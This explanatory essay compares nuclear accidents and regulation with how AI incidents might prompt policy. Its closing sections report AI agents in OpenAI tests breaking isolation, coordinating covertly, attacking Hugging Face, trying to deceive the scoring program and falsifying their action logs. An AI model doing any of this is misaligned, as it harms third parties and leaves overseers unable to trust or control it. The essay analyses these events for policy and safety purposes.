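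Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They multiplied 389 missing reactors by about 816,000 years of life gained for each additional plant. They warn against taking the result literally, because their pollution data begin only in 2001 and they could not measure the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down. The calculation also treats each missing reactor as a whole plant, although many plants have several reactors.

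The case for overreaction is stronger where governments closed working reactors, because we don't have to guess whether they would have been built. Makarin and colleagues cite research on Germany, which closed about half its nuclear plants after Fukushima. Power stations burned more fossil fuel, and the extra pollution and other costs came to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year.

### The NRC's rule changes in 2026

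The United States is now loosening nuclear regulation, partly in the belief that it had become excessive. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reform itself and speed up licensing. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. This principle requires plants to keep reducing doses as far as is practical, even when they are already below the legal limit. The legal limits would stay, and plants would have to take stricter precautions as doses approached them. In July the agency expected to finalize the rule within months. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes a second proposal, published the same day, to change licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites.

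Other changes are already final. In October the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse safety approvals that the Energy Department or the Department of War had given demonstration reactors. A rule announced on 30 October is meant to settle most disputed licensing cases in about a year, and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America. In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and major safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

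The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the radiation proposal lowers the standard of safety. "We're just removing the ambiguity", he told reporters (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). He expects little change at existing plants but thinks builders of small new reactors could move faster. A supporter of the change quoted by the American Institute of Physics complains that plants often apply ALARA by minimising doses regardless of whether this does more harm than good.

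Opponents reply that the science has not changed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* notes that the NRC itself reaffirmed the model behind ALARA, in which even the smallest dose adds some risk. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses, although the effect of very small doses is hard to detect. In the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations*, the nuclear engineer argues that loosening the rules without new evidence will not achieve the goal of speeding up nuclear development.

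The agency's independence is also in dispute. Lovering notes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without giving a cause soon after ordering the reforms. An official working on the new rules reportedly told others to assume the NRC would do whatever they told it.

These changes go beyond undoing an overreaction to Three Mile Island. ALARA has been in force for about 50 years, and both it and the safety committee predate the accident. If Koomey and Hultman are right about why utilities stopped ordering reactors, faster licensing may help somewhat, but it will not by itself make reactors cheap to build. Public fear is a smaller obstacle than it was. Bisconti Research (2026) found 77% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy and 23% against, though the figures include no undecided category and the question was broader than whether to build more plants.

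### Responses aimed at the wrong target

After Chernobyl, growth in reactor numbers fell most in democracies, although only the Soviet Union and its allies used the reactor design that had exploded. A 1987 referendum led Italy to close all its nuclear plants, according to AI Impacts, but the closures did not make the remaining Soviet reactors safer.

Building fewer new reactors may even have made nuclear power in democracies more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that operators kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates. After 1986, reactors in democracies became nearly four years older on average relative to those elsewhere. Older reactors and older designs have more accidents.

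Voters still had some reason to distrust their own plants. Poor management and secrecy can cause an accident in a reactor of any design, and reactors of an American type later melted down at Fukushima and contaminated the surrounding land. But those are reasons to inspect existing reactors, repair them or replace them with safer ones, and a halt to new construction does none of this.

Competitors of nuclear power helped shape the reaction. Makarin and colleagues estimate that US fossil fuel companies' political donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. They have stronger evidence that members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that appeared only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored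 by mining unions began to make more speeches against nuclear energy, but not more about health or hospitals. Anyone with a proposal ready can use what Kingdon calls a policy window, including people who want to weaken a rival.

Critics also say that American legislation after Three Mile Island did little for safety. Even after its reorganisation, the NRC sometimes failed to inspect plants, and its staff sometimes lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed to change, whereas INPO could draw on people who ran reactors. The criticism is reasonable when applied to Congress but too harsh on regulation in general, because the NRC made many of its useful changes under powers it already had.

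### Davis-Besse, 1977

Each accident followed a similar earlier incident that engineers understood well enough to see the danger. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, as Three Mile Island did. Water escaped through the valve, and the drop in pressure made some of the remaining water boil. The steam pushed water up into the tank where the operators measured its level, so the instrument showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it, and the operators cut back the emergency supply. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

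Davis-Besse escaped damage because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The Kemeny Commission later found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had investigated the incident and proposed in November 1977 that the company tell its customers not to shut off the emergency water too soon. In February 1978 a more senior colleague, Bert Dunn, wrote that the same event at full power would probably have uncovered the core and might have damaged the fuel.

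The company did not send the instruction. Its customer service staff worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system, so in August 1978 they asked another group of engineers about it. They were still waiting for an answer when the accident happened. An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately warned the company that a small leak could mislead operators in this way. At the NRC, an inspector named James Creswell spent months trying to get his superiors to take Davis-Besse seriously. He finally met two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

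### Leningrad, 1975

The Soviet forerunner to the Chernobyl accident did more damage. On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear plant were raising the power of a reactor of the same type after an interruption. They had withdrawn most of the control rods to overcome a build-up of xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and slows the reaction. Power surged in one part of the core, fuel overheated, and the metal tube holding it burst and released radioactivity. The Chernobyl reactor was in a similar state, with few rods in the core, before it exploded in 1986.

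In 1992, the IAEA's safety advisers published INSAG-7, a report on the causes of Chernobyl. It put much more weight on the reactor's design than their first report in 1986, which had mostly blamed the operators. The 1992 report concluded that the Leningrad accident and a 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl's own first reactor had already revealed major weaknesses in the design and operation of this type of reactor. These accidents led to very limited changes at most. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why. The ministry responsible for nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, a different ministry ran Chernobyl, and the Soviet system treated reactor accidents as secret.

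At Babcock & Wilcox, the warning circulated freely among people who could have acted on it, but nobody was responsible for making sure they did, so secrecy cannot explain the American failure. Neither earlier incident alarmed the public, so there was no outside pressure to resolve the problem.

Dunn had identified the mistake at Davis-Besse and its likely result more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the remedy was a letter to the other plants with the same kind of reactor. It is therefore a weak excuse that his warning was one among many reports of minor faults and is easy to pick out only in hindsight.

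## Whether the nuclear lessons carry over to AI

The fourth premise of the argument for warning shots is that AI would follow the same course as nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that reactors and warheads are physical objects, and that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes much faster than any institution.

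*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. People can still learn from a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI if they understand why it would fail. Many of the studies consider an AI version of the IAEA, for example, but researchers in several of them object that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, so some propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs. Another study concludes from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that a country putting off AI safety work because it trusted in a secret lead would probably find its rivals close behind.

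Hatz's finding is about how researchers use the analogy. It does not show that a scare would work for AI as it did for reactors. Whether it would depends on the particular differences between the two that critics raise.

### Tracing the harm to AI

Fallout from Chernobyl reached Swedish detectors within days, and it could only have come from a reactor. A disaster caused by AI may leave no such evidence of its source. Scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might look like any other virus. The company running the chatbot could search its records, if it had kept them and was willing to look. But a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts, or use a model that no company monitors.

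An AI failure inside a larger system could be just as confusing. If intensive care patients died because an AI system failed, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story.

Cyberattacks are often easier to trace to AI. When attackers breached Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the code changed so fast that an AI system was clearly writing it. But weeks after a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was still unclear whether AI had played any part.

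The contrast with nuclear accidents is real but easy to exaggerate. Everybody soon knew that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, but experts were still revising their account of the causes six years later. Governments adopted the two 1986 conventions without waiting for a settled explanation, because a duty to warn neighbouring countries makes sense whatever caused the accident. Governments could also adopt a duty to report AI incidents before experts agree on the causes. A dispute over whether AI was involved at all would be a much bigger obstacle.

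### More AI as the remedy

An AI-assisted attack could speed up AI development, because more AI may well protect companies from such attacks. Nuclear accidents differ in that building more reactors can't protect a town from them. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking operation, and argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page accompanying their book on the dangers of superintelligence, expect a similar reaction if a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say they must now hurry to build a system that can stop pandemics.

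The Soviet satellite Sputnik is a precedent for the response to an AI warning shot. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that an American admiral dismissed the satellite in 1957 as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". But the public was frightened, because a rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead, and the scare set off a space race.

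Using AI for defence can be an effective response to misuse, because defenders who get a powerful model before attackers do can find and fix the weaknesses attackers would use it to exploit. The same response is misdirected if the danger is that developers can't control the model, because a more powerful model makes that problem worse. A warning shot in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes is therefore more likely to lead to restraint than one in which it does what a criminal asks.

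### Getting used to incidents

The three nuclear events were sudden, while AI incidents may get worse gradually, and people may adjust to each one. Drones have dropped tear gas on crowds, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines. Neither caused a lasting public reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models cheated, lied or tried to escape during tests, and describe the response as a collective shrug. They expect people to treat more competent attempts as old news.

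But Three Mile Island alarmed Americans who had largely ignored earlier reactor accidents, so people can neglect a run of incidents and still pay attention to a later one. For cyberattacks, disruption to daily life seems to matter most. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, and demanded a ransom. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol across the southeastern United States, and the White House intervened.

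### Failures that nobody could survive or explain

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not first make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and governments might respond only to the dangers of weak systems. By contrast, the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was the same kind of machine as the reactors that people feared would cause worse accidents.

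Others reply that AI may be very capable in some ways and foolish in others. A flawed system might try to escape human control too early, fail, and frighten governments into cooperating before a more competent one existed. If they are right, some warning is more likely, but people might still not recognise the last one before it is too late. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* recommends planning for ambiguous warnings in particular.

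The same authors also argue that AI developers cannot learn from failures as engineers do. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable wiring fault near a leaky coolant line and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it much worse. NASA could then change the spacecraft. AI developers train a model without designing its inner workings, so when it misbehaves they usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. The reforms after Three Mile Island depended on a diagnosis as detailed as NASA's, which identified the valve and the misleading instruments involved.

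Some precautions, however, work even when nobody knows what caused the failure. A containment building holds in radioactive material regardless of what caused the meltdown, and running a model on a computer with no outside connection limits what it can do regardless of why it misbehaves. Such precautions for AI become less reliable as models get better at finding gaps in them.

### Who has to be prepared

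Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster helps only if the public already understands the danger. Otherwise, people would be shocked but not know what the event meant or what to demand. The campaigners conclude that nobody should hope for a disaster, and that the work of persuading people is the same whether or not one comes.

Nuclear history supports part of this argument. Most Americans in 1979 did not know how a relief valve worked, but the utilities did not need public understanding to set up INPO. The 1963 hotline depended on officials who had a proposal ready. Prepared specialists were enough for technical reforms like these. Companies and governments would have to give up far more for a pause, so it would probably need the broad public support that the campaigners want to build.

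Prepared officials can also use a crisis to pursue a policy only loosely connected to it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the US invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were ready to propose one.

### Nuclear weapons as the better comparison

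The AI researcher David Krueger argued in August 2026, in *Warning Shots: A Theory*, that reactor accidents are the wrong comparison and that governments may not need a disaster before they act. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident because their own lives were not clearly at risk, but advanced AI could kill everyone, including them. Krueger thinks that if they understood this, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anybody had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

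Governments took the bomb seriously before the first test in July 1945, but the United States and Britain responded by building it. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, but he had limited success at best, according to one of the studies Hatz reviewed. During the war, another physicist, Niels Bohr, appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control, but the United States did not put a formal plan to the United Nations until 1946, after it had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

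That proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have given an international body control of the world's uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Hatz's sources also attribute the plan's failure to the growing Cold War, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and reluctance to give up sovereignty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. By then, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

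Krueger is right that governments can take a new danger seriously without a disaster. But the history of the bomb is poor evidence that they will then show restraint, since they first responded by racing to build it, and the plan for joint control failed even after two cities had been destroyed. A bomb was useful to the country that owned it, whereas an AI that nobody could control would threaten its makers too. That gives rivals a stronger reason to agree on limits, if their leaders believe the threat is real. After 1945 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but there is no such consensus about AI.

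### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, on hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but mistakes in the test made some of the exercises impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models.

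METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the exercises. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the data, so they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the program. OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small, successful falsifications.

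In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports having expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately to steal answers. Cotra judged that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra also forecast that within another six months agents would probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they might conceal it well enough that nobody would get such a clear warning again. This personal forecast assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and it is uncertain how far that behaviour would extend to a long campaign against people.

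The break-in does well on two of the conditions set out earlier for a successful warning shot, surprise and attribution, but less well on public impact.

| Condition | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|
| Early enough | Probably, though Cotra expected much greater danger within months |
| Strong impression | Yes among specialists; it disrupted no service that most people depend on |
| Sudden | Partly; the attack took about two days, but details emerged over six weeks |
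| Surprising | Yes, even to an investigator |
| Blamed on AI | Yes; OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible |
| Backlash against AI development | Partly; there were calls to slow down, which the US president rejected |
| Workable policy at hand | Yes for audits and incident reports, less clearly for a slowdown |

The investigation also tests the claim that nobody can diagnose an AI failure. METR and its partner Redwood Research reconstructed the attack and corrected the natural assumption that the agents were trying to get the answers. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said the report discloses any other important removals. The investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

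METR could describe the agents' reasoning, but it did not establish what in their training led them to behave this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data. They could also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed. That would come closer to what NASA did after Apollo 1. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, whereas President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

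### What followed the break-in

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to review the results. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The same day, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

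The break-in was at most one cause of the accord. The White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI in general, and the executives also discussed local opposition to data centres. Some companies had already taken or committed to some of the promised steps. Rugaber and colleagues report that the computer scientist Robin Jia, a critic of the accord, cited the recent hacking incidents as a reason to put less faith in self-policing.

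A few companies showed more caution than the president. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slowdown, and said at the White House that the technology had "very real risks". The day before, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. The break-in may have contributed to these decisions, but neither man mentioned it in the remarks Rugaber and colleagues quote. A company can reverse such a decision if a competitor gets ahead.

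During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a kind of AI hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from the White House and China's State Council. In November, before another meeting between the two leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should also cover ways to test advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

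The agreement came about eleven weeks after the break-in, while the 1963 hotline agreement took almost eight months. But the 1963 text set out how the line would work. As of mid-November 2026, public statements about the AI channel did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel's purpose is closer to that of the Early Notification Convention than to that of the hotline, but the statements do not specify which incidents either government must report.

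Fear played a smaller part than it had in 1962, at least on the American side. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted to do anything with China, "because we're leading". At talks in New York before the summit, economic officials from both countries had discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit was one of several planned meetings between the leaders in 2026, and its agenda also included trade and Iran. The break-in may have made the channel easier to agree on, but the only results that clearly depended on the break-in were the investigations by OpenAI, METR and Redwood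 Research.
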